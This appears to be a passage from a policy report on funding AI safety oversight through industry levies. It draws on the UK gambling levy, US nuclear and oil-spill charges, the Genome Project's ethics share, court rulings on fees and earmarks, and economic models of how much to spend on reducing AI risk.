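Britain charges gambling companies a fixed percentage of what they win from customers, so the money rises with the industry's takings. None of the drug or finance charges works quite this way, so the gambling levy is the nearest model for a charge on AI revenue that pays for research into harm. In the United States, nuclear plants pay most of their regulator's budget, and a charge on crude oil has built up a reserve for accidents. The Human Genome Project, the public effort that mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, set aside a share of its budget to study the project's effects on society.

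| | Base | Does the money grow with the industry? | Who spends it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling levy | Operators' takings | Yes, a year late | Health and research bodies | Upheaval among the bodies that spend it |
| Nuclear fees | The regulator's costs | No | The regulator | Closures raise the other plants' bills |
| Oil spill charge | Barrels | With volume, not price | Coast Guard and other agencies | Congress keeps letting it expire |
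| Genome ethics share | A public research budget | Only with public research | Research funders | Little direct hold on policy |

### A percentage of what gamblers lose

The levy began in April 2025 and is charged on gross gambling yield. Lewis Silkin's *Statutory levy and online slot stake limits to be introduced* (2024) defines this as what operators keep after paying out winnings but before deducting their running costs, so an operator that loses money still pays. If customers bet £100 million on a website and win back £90 million, the yield is £10 million and the operator owes £110,000.

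The government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, lists the rates:

| Type of operator | Share of yield |
|---|---|
| Online gambling, gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos, betting shops | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, adult arcades, bingo halls | 0.2% |
| Family arcades, pool betting, gaming-machine suppliers, charity lotteries | 0.1% |

The National Lottery is exempt, and the government doesn't collect bills below £10. Rates vary widely between sectors. Adult arcades kept £761.4 million in the latest year, according to *UK gambling yield up 4% to £17.5bn* (Evans, 2026). They would owe about £1.5 million on that, whereas online casinos with the same takings would owe £8.4 million. An AI levy could similarly charge developers of the most capable models a higher rate, though lobbyists could contest each extra rate.

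The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the government had expected. According to Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators*, the government had increased several of its proposed rates to lift the forecast from £84 million to between £90 million and £100 million. The extra money goes to research, prevention and treatment, whereas under cost recovery it would have gone back to the companies.

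Growth in the industry should now raise the total further. The industry's yield reached a record £17.5 billion in the year to March 2026. Online casino yield grew by 14.8 per cent to £5.7 billion (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*). That growth alone adds about £8 million to the levy, though a 6.6 per cent fall in online betting will offset part of it.

Each bill is based on the previous year's takings. For the first bills, the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry and collects the levy, multiplied nine months of figures by four-thirds to estimate a full year. The year's delay makes little difference in an industry growing by 4 per cent a year. But if an AI company's revenue grew tenfold in a year, a levy of 1.1 per cent on the earlier figure would be 0.11 per cent of its current revenue.

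### Why voluntary payments gave way to a levy

Before 2025 the Gambling Commission required operators to give money every year to organisations working on research, education or treatment, but it did not set an amount, and operators chose the recipients. A generous operator bore a cost that its rivals could avoid, charities could not count on the next year's donations, and researchers depended on the companies whose products they studied. The government seems to have had these problems in mind when it sought a system that was "sustainable and equitable" and funding that people trusted.

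AI companies' gifts to public safety work have the same faults. Gambling operators may still give money voluntarily, but Bird & Bird's *Gambling Commission issues new guidance on the statutory levy* explains that these gifts do not reduce the levy they owe. An AI levy would need the same rule, or a company could meet its obligation by funding a laboratory it expected to be friendly.

Public bodies now decide how to spend the money, in fixed proportions:

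- Half, or about £60 million, goes to treatment. NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments commission it.
- Prevention gets 30 per cent, about £36 million, through the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities in England and the same two governments.
- Research gets 20 per cent, about £24 million. Most of it goes to UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, and a small part to the Gambling Commission.

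The grants go to a wide range of groups. The prevention fund for England lists 40 charities and other organisations (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). Glasgow will receive £3.44 million over three years (Evans, 2026, *Glasgow awarded levy grant to tackle gambling-related harms*).

The levy does not pay for ordinary supervision of gambling companies. An AI law that copied it exactly would fund research but leave inspectors and model testers dependent on appropriations. Legislators could add a share for them, but they would have to fix the proportions before knowing which kind of work does the most good, and the proportions would not adjust to new evidence.

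The industry objects mainly to the rates. The Betting and Gaming Council, a trade association, supported a mandatory levy but called the increase an "effective tax hike" and a "hammer blow" to independent bookmakers. That looks exaggerated, since a small bookmaker whose shops keep £500,000 a year after paying out winnings owes £2,500, although this could still hurt a business that barely breaks even.

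Spending the money has been harder than collecting it, as with the European Union's platform fee. The government is abolishing NHS England, the body it chose to commission treatment (SBC News, 2025). More than a year after the levy began, *The fragility of gambling recovery care* (Storer, 2026) still called the national support network "delicate". It is too early to say whether the levy has reduced gambling harm.

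### How a nuclear plant's bill depends on the others

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors. Congress sets its budget, and the law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of it from the companies it regulates, apart from certain excluded costs. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives a budget of $971.5 million for fiscal 2026. Taxpayers cover $152.6 million of that, including homeland security work and fee exemptions for non-profit colleges. The other $818.8 million comes from fees.

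The first is an hourly fee for particular services, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. The standard rate is $337, and these fees should raise $188.2 million. The NRC works out the rate by dividing $788.9 million of salaries and overheads by the 2.34 million hours its staff are expected to spend directly on regulation. More than half of the $337 pays for overheads.

Yearly fees cover the remaining $630.6 million. For an operating reactor, the calculation is

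*yearly fee = (cost of regulating reactors − hourly fees from reactors + small adjustments) ÷ number of reactors*

In 2026 that is

*($682.4 million − $158.6 million + $3.8 million) ÷ 95 = $5.55 million*

Each reactor also owes $325,000 towards the regulation of spent fuel and closed plants, which makes $5.88 million in all.

When a reactor closes, the owners of the remaining reactors split its share of the yearly fees unless the NRC cuts its costs. If ten of the 95 reactors closed and the costs stayed the same, the fee for each of the other 85 would rise by about $650,000, to $6.21 million. The return of the Palisades plant in Michigan to operating status in 2025 spread the fees over more reactors. Without it, the fee for each of the other 94 would have been about $59,000 higher.

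Higher fees might in principle push the weakest plants to close and so raise fees again for the rest, but fees alone would rarely close a large reactor, which sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity a year. The NRC would also save some money when a plant closed, because closed plants need less inspection.

Existing plants can pay more even when the regulator becomes more efficient. The NRC needed fewer hours to review licence renewals and had finished a large review of a new reactor design, so it expected hourly fees from reactors to fall by $15.5 million. Its budget still rose, and the drop in hourly fees added about $163,000 to each reactor's yearly fee, which went up by $235,000 in total.

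Staff cuts had a similar effect on the hourly rate. The NRC expected to lose the equivalent of about 121 full-time staff who work directly on regulation, mostly because people accepted offers to resign. Its overheads hardly fell, so each remaining staff hour had to cover more of them, and the rate rose from $318 to $337. As at the Office of Financial Research, industry funding did not stop an administration from shrinking the workforce.

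A 2025 executive order has since led the NRC to cap its hourly fees for certain reviews, starting in August 2026. The caps are meant to make costs predictable and reinforce deadlines that the commission has yet to set. But the law still requires the NRC to recover its costs, so if a review runs over its cap, existing plants will presumably pay for the extra hours through their yearly fees.

### Cheaper reviews for new reactor designs

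The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, made reviews cheaper for developers of advanced reactors. Since October 2025 they have paid a reduced hourly rate, now $154, for most review work. It covers the salaries of the NRC's reactor staff but not overheads. A review that takes 20,000 hours costs the developer $3.1 million instead of $6.7 million.

Taxpayers cover the difference, $19.4 million in 2026, so the discount does not raise older plants' bills. By contrast, other drug companies normally cover the Food and Drug Administration's discounts. The act also moved $20.6 million of work on nuclear exports and international cooperation from fees to taxpayers, along with the cost of reviewing certain sites for advanced reactors on government land.

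An AI law could use the same method to help small developers, by charging them only for the testers' time and paying the overheads from general revenue. Larger developers would then have no reason to oppose the discount, but part of the office's budget would again depend on taxpayers.

As with other forms of cost recovery, the NRC's income does not follow the size of the industry. Congress raised the agency's 2026 budget by 2.9 per cent, mainly for work on advanced reactors and construction for an office move.

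### Saving up for the next oil spill

Most of the charges so far pay for work in the same year or the next. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund instead collects money before an accident, so the government can start cleaning up without waiting for Congress or a court. Congress created the fund in 1986, but its charge on oil took effect only in January 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez had spilled about 11 million gallons off Alaska. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) explains how it works:

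1. Oil companies pay a few cents on each barrel of American crude oil and imported petroleum. The money earns interest until the government needs it.
2. After a spill, the government can draw on the fund at once to pay for the response, for damage to nature and for claims from people who have lost property or income. These withdrawals may not exceed $150 million a year unless Congress approves more.
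3. The government then pursues the polluter for the money and puts what it recovers back into the fund.

The fund may spend at most $1.5 billion on any one incident, including at most $750 million for damage to nature. Congress raised the overall limit from $1 billion in a law for fiscal 2023. The limit stops one disaster from emptying the fund, but it is low compared with the cost of the worst accidents. BP and the other companies responsible for the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster of 2010 paid about $67 billion. The fund's limit would have covered about 2 per cent of that, and its entire balance of $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024 would have covered 14 per cent.

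The fund coped with Deepwater Horizon because BP was rich enough to pay. It would be risky to assume the same of an AI company, since a small one that published a dangerous model might have almost no money to recover. A reserve could still pay for the first weeks of a response, when a government needs outside experts and computing power quickly.

The charge is no longer in force. Congress set it at 5 cents a barrel and later raised it to 8 and then 9 cents, but always with an expiry date:

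| Period | Charge in force? |
|---|---|
| 1990 to 1994 | Yes |
| 1995 to 2005 | No |
| 2006 to 2018 | Yes |
| 2019 | No |
| 2020 to 2025 | Yes |
| From January 2026 | No |

The IRS has confirmed the latest expiry, and The Tax Adviser still described the charge as expired in June 2026. Bills to raise the charge to 10 cents and remove its expiry date failed in the previous Congress.

A commentary in Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, called the latest lapse a tax break that exposes the country to the risk of major spills. But there is a reasonable case for the pause. The fund earned $362 million in interest in fiscal 2024, more than it has lately been spending, so it can keep growing for now without the charge. The earlier eleven-year lapse was more worrying, since the balance had fallen to $485 million by fiscal 2006. Congress could have kept the balance from getting too high or too low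 by suspending the charge above one threshold and restoring it below a lower one.

Revenue grows with the number of barrels, not the price of oil, and inflation erodes the value of the 9-cent charge. Congress tied a second charge on the same barrels to inflation. That charge, now 18 cents, pays for cleaning up sites contaminated with hazardous chemicals. A fixed charge per AI token would need a similar adjustment.

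The fund can pay to clean up any kind of oil, but in 2011 the IRS decided that crude oil from oil sands was not subject to the charge. An AI fund could have a similar gap between what it covers and what it charges for if it responded to incidents involving open-weight models but charged only companies that sell access to their models.

### Five per cent for the ethics of genetics

The Human Genome Project funded its ethics programme from its own budget rather than from a levy on industry. James Watson, who ran the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced the idea in October 1988 in answer to a reporter's question. Juengst, who ran the ethics programme from 1990 to 1994, writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that the announcement surprised Congress as much as it surprised the scientists. The NIH set aside 3 per cent of its project budget at first and 5 per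 cent from 1991, and a 1993 law made 5 per cent the minimum. The Department of Energy, which also funded the project, set aside 3 per cent after Senator Al Gore pressed it to. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want a much larger share, a third of AI research budgets, to go to safety and ethical use.

The money grew with public spending on genetics. The NIH programme had $1.57 million in fiscal 1990 and about $22 million in 2020, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). But companies that sell genetic tests paid nothing under the rule, however fast they grew. A share of public AI research spending would similarly collect nothing from the private laboratories that do most of the leading work. A share tied to one project can also end when the project does, as the Department of Energy's programme did after the first genome sequence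 was completed.

By the end of fiscal 1999, the two agencies had spent more than $76 million. Some of the results are easy to trace. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who helped run the NIH programme, describe seven studies of genetic testing for cystic fibrosis. The studies informed a 1997 expert conference, whose recommendations became the basis for doctors' guidelines.

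In 1995 another group recommended that scientists ask donors for consent again before using their stored blood and tissue in new research. Many scientists objected to the cost and delay, but the recommendations later shaped standard practice. The programme's staff also helped the genome project recruit more donors and obtain proper consent after it emerged that most of the DNA for the first sequence came from one person.

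The programme's effect on the law is harder to isolate. Dolan and colleagues credit it with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which protects Americans from genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers, and to the evidence behind a Supreme Court ruling against patents on human genes, but many other people worked on both.

### A programme that could study policy but not make it

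Critics said from early on that the ethics programme had little influence on policy. It had promised to develop "policy options", but it mainly gave grants to academics, and its advisory working group had no power over other parts of government. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee recommended a separate advisory commission, funded with some of the grant money. Boyer and McEwen concede that neither the working group nor the grant programme was well placed to make policy.

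The arrangement broke down in 1996. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the working group's plan for a book on genetics and behaviour. Lori Andrews, the lawyer who led the group, resigned and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public statements. Collins denied silencing the group but said that its autonomy had "some limits". An outside review recommended moving policy work to a committee under the health secretary, and by 1997 the original working group no longer existed.

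Watson may never have wanted a powerful programme. Andrews recalled hearing him ask for "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". This is one opponent's memory, and Watson could have been joking, but *Grand Challenges in Global Health* also quotes him as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked." According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that the programme could not be truly independent inside the project it studied. The paper still recommends giving 5 per cent of geoengineering research money to similar studies, provided that they are independent.

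Juengst replied that the grants left researchers free to criticise. Academics proposed their own topics, and other academics judged the proposals. Some grantees questioned how the genome project set its priorities and promoted itself. One geneticist called the project the only federal science programme that "feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst also argued that a lasting community of experts could influence policy in more ways than a government commission. But Juengst accepted that the programme took the value of genome research for granted and would not fund studies of whether the money should go elsewhere. An AI safety fund with the same limit could pay for research on how to train a powerful model safely, but not on whether to train it.

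Boyer and McEwen add that research critics dismissed as too speculative, including early studies of genetic discrimination, often proved the most influential. Much of this defence comes from people the programme employed or funded, so some caution is sensible. The cystic fibrosis guidelines and consent rules are better evidence than the general claims, because each step from grant to practice is on record.

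Dolan and colleagues think funders should not demand an immediate effect on policy from every grant. They would prefer that agencies outside the NIH make policy and that the funder state clearly who must turn research into practical advice. An AI research fund could do this by requiring a body such as the EU's AI Office to respond publicly to important findings within, say, three months. In genetics, the discrimination law came 18 years after the ethics programme began. Speed would matter more for AI, because companies often release several new models a year.

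## Who controls the money: legislatures, courts and earmarks

When AI developers pay for a safety office, control of its budget depends on who sets the rate and who decides what happens to any money left over. It also depends on whether the receipts go to the office or to the treasury, and whether the legislature must vote before the office can spend them.

American charges differ on all of these points. Cases about two of the four charges below reached the Supreme Court. They are the fees that pay for pipeline safety and the payments telephone companies make to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for "universal service", meaning affordable service for groups such as poor and rural customers.

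| Charge | Who sets the rate | Yearly vote before spending? | What happens to a surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC's charge on banks | The OCC | No | The OCC keeps it or lowers its rates |
| SEC's fee on share trades | The SEC, to match its appropriation | Yes | The rate falls |
| Pipeline safety fees, as of 1989 | The Transportation Department, within limits in the law | Yes | Fees may exceed the appropriation by at most 5% |
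| Universal service payments | The FCC, every quarter | No | The next quarter's rate falls |

Pipeline companies paid for their own regulation, but Congress still decided every year how much the regulator could spend. Congress does not set annual spending for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

### Fees and taxes in American law

American courts have generally called a charge a fee if it gives the payer a benefit that the rest of society doesn't share, and a tax if the public benefits. A charge for AI safety is hard to classify. A developer may value a government test that reassures its customers, but checking whether a model would help with biological weapons mostly benefits people who have never dealt with the company.

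The difference between a fee and a tax matters because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, not to agencies. The Supreme Court relied on that difference in *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974). The FCC spent about $1.1 million a year on regulating cable television and charged cable companies 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover it, under a 1952 law that lets any federal agency charge for its services. The Court held that the law did not let the FCC recover the whole cost of supervising the industry. Part of the supervision protected the public, and the FCC could charge companies only for the value they received themselves.

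Under that general law, CAISI could perhaps charge a developer for a test it had requested, but CAISI would need a separate law to divide its whole budget among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Court left open how much freedom such a law could give an agency.

The Supreme Court answered much of that question in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co* (1989). Congress had told the Transportation Department to charge pipeline operators for two safety programmes. Mid-America received a bill for $53,023.52, at $6.41 a mile, paid it under protest and sued. It argued that the charge was really a tax, and that Congress had to give much stricter instructions than usual when it handed over its taxing power. The justices unanimously disagreed, ruling that for either a fee or a tax, Congress need only give an agency enough guidance for a court to check whether the agency has followed it.

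The justices never decided whether the charge was a fee or a tax, so the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Rule User Fees Are Not Taxes, Averting $22-Billion Budget Headache* is wrong. According to the article, the government fought so hard over about $9 million of fees because the Justice Department feared the case would put federal user fees in general at risk.

The pipeline law gave the department plenty of guidance. The department could charge only companies covered by the two safety programmes, and could spend the money only on those programmes. It had to base the fees on miles of pipe, volume carried multiplied by distance, revenue, or a mix of these. It chose miles, partly because a long, thin pipe needs at least as much inspection as a short, wide one. It also exempted the smallest operators, whose fees would have cost more to collect than they raised.

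Congress could therefore make AI developers pay for testing that mainly protects other people, as long as it says so clearly. It could also let officials choose whether to base the charge on, say, revenue or training compute. The pipeline law's fee cap would be a poor model, though, because it limited total fees to 105 per cent of the year's appropriation. Under such a cap, if Congress voted $50 million for a safety office, developers could pay at most $52.5 million, however fast their revenue grew. Congress chose that limit, and the ruling does not require it.

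### Money without a yearly vote

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law". Groups representing payday lenders argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) funding broke this rule because the bureau can draw money every year, up to a ceiling, without a new vote. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two, holding that an appropriation only has to identify a source of money and a purpose. The Constitution sets a time limit only on money for the army, at two years, and the first Congress let the customs service and the post office fund themselves from the money they collected.

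The lenders objected that Congress could then fund every civilian agency this way and leave no real financial check on the executive. The Court replied that Congress's power over public money extends beyond this clause, and that the lenders had offered no good argument for reading more into the clause.

A single law could give a safety office 0.1 per cent of AI companies' revenue every year, indefinitely. The CFPB's funding has a ceiling, so it is not an exact precedent for a levy without one. The customs service is an encouraging precedent, because the law let it fund itself indefinitely from the money it collected.

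### A charge without a number

The remaining question was whether Congress may leave the amount of a charge to an agency. The universal service law sets neither a rate nor a maximum. The FCC works out the rate each quarter:

*rate = the fund's expected costs ÷ telephone companies' expected revenue*

For the first quarter of 2022 the rate was 25.2 per cent, so a company that expected $10 million of revenue from the covered services owed $2.52 million. The organisation Consumers' Research sued, arguing that Congress had given away its taxing power by setting no numerical limit.

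The Supreme Court upheld the charge by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The law tells the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for universal service, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC must raise enough to fund the program but no more. A numerical cap alone might not restrain the FCC, since a limit of $5 trillion would let it charge whatever it liked. Congress instead restrained the FCC by specifying whom the fund should help and with what kinds of service. The majority also called the line between taxes and fees "a morass" and again declined to draw it.

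Congress could therefore order developers to pay the office whatever is sufficient to test every model above a given amount of training compute. An order to pay whatever is sufficient to make AI safe would be much riskier in court, because nobody could tell when the office had collected enough. A fee set at whatever is sufficient would also only cover the office's costs, so its income would not grow with developers' revenue.

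Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, considered the law closer to a "blank check", SCOTUSblog reports. The dissenters wanted Congress to set a rate or perhaps a cap. A fixed-rate levy, which grows with the industry, would meet even that stricter test, so it is the easiest kind of charge to defend on this point. These rulings concern what Congress may do, so they don't settle whether New York's charge on developers is valid under state law.

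### The British rule

In Britain, the distinction between a tax and a fee has more to do with who keeps the money. The classification can affect whether a public body is likely to keep its income or see it go towards general government spending, according to the national statistics office (ONS, 2019).

HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook for British public bodies, says that compulsory levies normally count as taxes, even if they pay for a regulator. The same is true of charges set above cost and charges that make large businesses pay more than small ones for a service that costs the same to provide. A levy on AI revenue would almost certainly be a tax under these rules.

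AISI could not introduce a levy on its own authority. A new charge needs the Treasury's consent and normally an act of Parliament, although ministers can settle the details later in regulations. According to HM Treasury's letter *Service Level Costing & Income* (2026), if Parliament requires a service but gives no clear authority to charge for it, charging is probably unlawful and taxpayers should pay. The letter also generally excludes enforcement costs from fees, so a fee for testing could not also pay for prosecuting developers.

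Even with an act of Parliament, AISI might not get the money. The Treasury may let a regulator keep the money from a levy if that is efficient and in the public interest, but Parliament still approves most spending one year at a time. If AISI had permission to spend £100 million and spent £80 million, it would need the Treasury's approval and a new vote in Parliament to use the other £20 million the next year.

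The Treasury also dislikes earmarks. Its rulebook calls new taxes for particular new spending "rarely acceptable", because ministers want to be free to change their minds. The gambling levy was an exception.

### What an earmark protects, and from whom

One argument for an earmark is that it keeps an agency funded when politicians cannot agree. Either chamber of Congress can block a yearly appropriation by doing nothing, whereas funding under a standing law continues unless both chambers vote to change it. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group that favours such funding, describes the result as a "steady and predictable revenue stream" in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America*, and notes that Congress has long funded nearly all financial regulators this way. A safety office could use that stability to offer testers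 permanent jobs.

Companies may also accept a charge more readily if they know where the money goes. Telephone companies' trade associations defended the universal service charge in court even though their members pay it, largely because many members also receive subsidies from the fund. AI developers would get no subsidies, but a careful developer might welcome inspections of its less careful rivals. An earmark doesn't guarantee that companies will accept a charge, and Mid-America sued even though the law reserved its $53,000 for pipeline safety.

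The main objection is that this arrangement protects bad agencies as well as good ones. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024) quotes the Court's remark that Congress had "diminished this accountability" by not making the bureau request money each year. If a safety office spent years on useless tests, legislators would have to pass a new law to stop it. An earmark also does not protect an office from its own government. The CFPB and the Office of Financial Research both shrank because the administration wanted them smaller.

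An earmark can also give an office the wrong amount. Suppose a safety office needs $150 million a year and receives 0.1 per cent of the industry's revenue. If revenue is $100 billion, the office is $50 million short. If revenue is $300 billion, it has $150 million too much, and the earmark bars anyone from spending the surplus on other work, such as watching for new diseases, even if that would do more to protect people from an AI-assisted biological attack. A legislature can cover a shortfall from taxes fairly easily, but a surplus is harder to correct because the office will usually spend it.

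A levy may also add nothing to the budget, because money from companies may replace money that the legislature would have voted anyway. Before the cable television case, committees of Congress had urged the FCC to raise its fees, which then equalled about a quarter of its appropriation, so that taxpayers would not "bear any part of the load". The committees wanted to replace taxpayers' money rather than enlarge the commission. The triggers in the drug-fee law exist to prevent this kind of substitution.

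### Emergency calls and insurance

Governments sometimes spend earmarked money on other things. American states and local governments charge telephone customers a fee for the 911 emergency service. In 2023 Nevada, New Jersey and New York diverted $215.7 million in these fees, about 5.35 per cent of the total that states and other jurisdictions collected, according to the FCC's *16th Annual 911 Fee Report* (2024). All three spent some of it on other public safety programmes. New Jersey and New York also spent some on things unrelated to public safety, or did not specify the use.

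States have diverted the fees for years, although Congress has passed measures to limit this and the FCC names the states responsible in its annual report. FCC (2019) counted five states that diverted a total of $197.9 million in 2018. Fewer states now divert the fees, but the total is slightly higher. The earmarks still mostly worked, since almost 95 per cent of the money was not diverted in 2023.

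New York has also spent money collected for a regulator's expenses on other programmes, and that regulator is now part of the Department of Financial Services, which will supervise AI developers. In 2008 the state's insurers were paying more than $340 million a year towards the expenses of their regulator. Of that, $111 million went to programmes outside insurance regulation, and the governor wanted to add another $140 million, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NYIA opposes tax proposal* (2008). The insurers' trade association later put the share going to other agencies at 70 per cent, in Insurance Journal's *NYIA* (2015), but the figure comes from the insurers' side, which was suing the state at the time.

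A state appeals court ruled against the challengers, holding that insurers could lawfully be charged for programmes run by other departments, as New York Appellate Digest's *Department of Finance Properly Included the Costs of Sub-Allocated Programs* (2016) reports. AI developers have somewhat better protection, because the RAISE Act charges them only for the cost of administering that act. But the cost includes "indirect" expenses, and a state short of money could interpret that word broadly.

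### Writing the law

A law creating an AI safety levy should itself specify who pays, at what rate, how revenue is defined, and which work the money funds. That would satisfy the strictest of the American judges. It would also avoid the European Commission's mistake over platform fees. The Commission lost that case because it had set out the method for calculating the fees in the wrong kind of legal document.

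The law also needs a ceiling, but a fixed one would eventually stop the budget from growing. Legislators could set a new ceiling every five years, which would give them a regular chance to review whether the office needs the money. If they failed to agree, the old ceiling would stay in force and the office would keep its existing income.

The spending vote is the hardest part to design, since a yearly vote on the whole budget would bring back the problem the levy was meant to solve. As a compromise, legislators could vote on only part of the budget. If the levy raised $200 million, the law could release the first $100 million automatically and leave Congress to vote on the rest. A deadlock would then halt the office's expansion without closing its laboratories. Parliament could do something similar, since Britain already makes some payments from the government's main account without a yearly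 vote. The office could keep unspent money up to, say, six months' costs, and any excess would reduce developers' next bills.

Finally, the office should publish accounts that let outsiders check all this. British public bodies must already report what they charge, what each service costs, their total income, any subsidy or overcharging, and their legal authority for the charge. These rules have not been enough to make charges match costs. The NAO, which audits British public spending, found that none of the services it examined consistently recovered its costs, which it blamed partly on weak Treasury oversight. An AI safety office should also publish how much it receives from general taxation each year and how much it passes to other agencies. Outsiders could then see if the legislature cut its own contribution as the levy grew.

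## How much public spending on AI safety could be justified

Legislators who create an AI safety levy have to choose a rate or a ceiling, but they can't work out from the industry's size how much money would be useful. Economists usually assess how much to spend on a programme by comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent.

### What a lower risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this method to the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. That value reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1 per cent risk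 of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

Jones's main case rests on four assumptions:

- Without any safety spending, there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves whatever is left of the removable part.
- Only people alive today count.

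If *Y* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, then

*remaining risk = 1% × (½ + ½ × ½^Y)*

A country should keep spending until another dollar on safety does no more good than another dollar of ordinary consumption. Jones turns this into a rule:

*share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. For a quick estimate, Jones sets effectiveness at 0.01, the risk at 1 per cent and the value of a life at 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying the three gives spending of 1.8 per cent of GDP. The full model gives 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is half as large. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with varying assumptions. The average was 8.1 per cent, but a third of the runs gave zero.

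For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP by restricting activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount.

### An error of scale

These results are too high given the paper's own value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, but cutting the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent would be worth only about $33,000 per person.

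The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The rule compares ten years of spending with the value of a life, so it should value that life at 18 ten-year blocks of consumption, but Jones uses 180 single years. Correcting this cuts the quick estimate to 0.18 per cent of GDP, still about $50 billion a year for the United States. In the full model, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the 15.8 per cent result applies to a 10 per cent risk rather than a 1 per cent risk.

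The answer depends most on the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it. With the correction, Jones's model gives these yearly shares of GDP:

| Chance of catastrophe without spending | A year's GDP removes 10% of the removable risk | Removes 20% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 0 | 7.2% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 22.3% | 23.2% |

The case for very heavy spending therefore depends on a risk well above 1 per cent, or on some concern for people not yet born. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, though not necessarily within ten years. When Jones varies the model to count one future generation as well, the best share to spend at a 1 per cent risk rises from zero to 2.7 per cent.

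The zeros in the table come from an assumption about how much the first dollars achieve. Nobody has measured this, so the zeros don't show that a small testing institute wastes money. In the full model, the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the thousandth billion. But if the quick estimate's effectiveness of 0.01 holds at every level of spending, the early money does far more than the later money.

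Suppose the United States raised its spending on AI safety from $100 million to $1 billion a year for ten years, and the risk was 1 per cent. The extra $9 billion would have to prevent 900 expected deaths to be worthwhile. Under the full model's assumptions, it would prevent about 370 among Americans. Under the same paper's assumption of a constant effectiveness of 0.01, it would prevent about 77,000, roughly 200 times as many.

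### Other models

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach an even larger sum in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid AI catastrophe, even using AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimates of the risk. But in their comparison the payments continue for ever and make a good outcome certain, and in the main case AI raises economic growth to 30 per cent a year. The 10 per cent is therefore the most that complete safety would be worth, and a real programme is worth correspondingly less because it removes only part of the risk.

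*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what it would gain by doing so. If such a system had good reasons to leave people alone, the risk and the justified spending would both be smaller. This argument does not apply to the danger of people using AI to make weapons.

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips that run AI and use the revenue for safety research. The model gives little guidance on the tax rate, since the spending it supports ranges from nothing to a fifth of GDP.

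### Working backwards from the cost

A legislature can avoid some of this guesswork with break-even analysis, which starts with a budget and calculates how much good it would have to do to justify the cost. If preventing one death is valued at $10 million, a budget of $100 million a year has to prevent ten expected deaths a year, and $1 billion a year has to prevent a hundred.

The research organisation RAND has used this approach for AI. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), RAND's 2026 report *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* tests whether a large national research programme could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. RAND says its October 2025 report examines what must be true for preventing, limiting and responding to AI disasters to be worth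 the cost.

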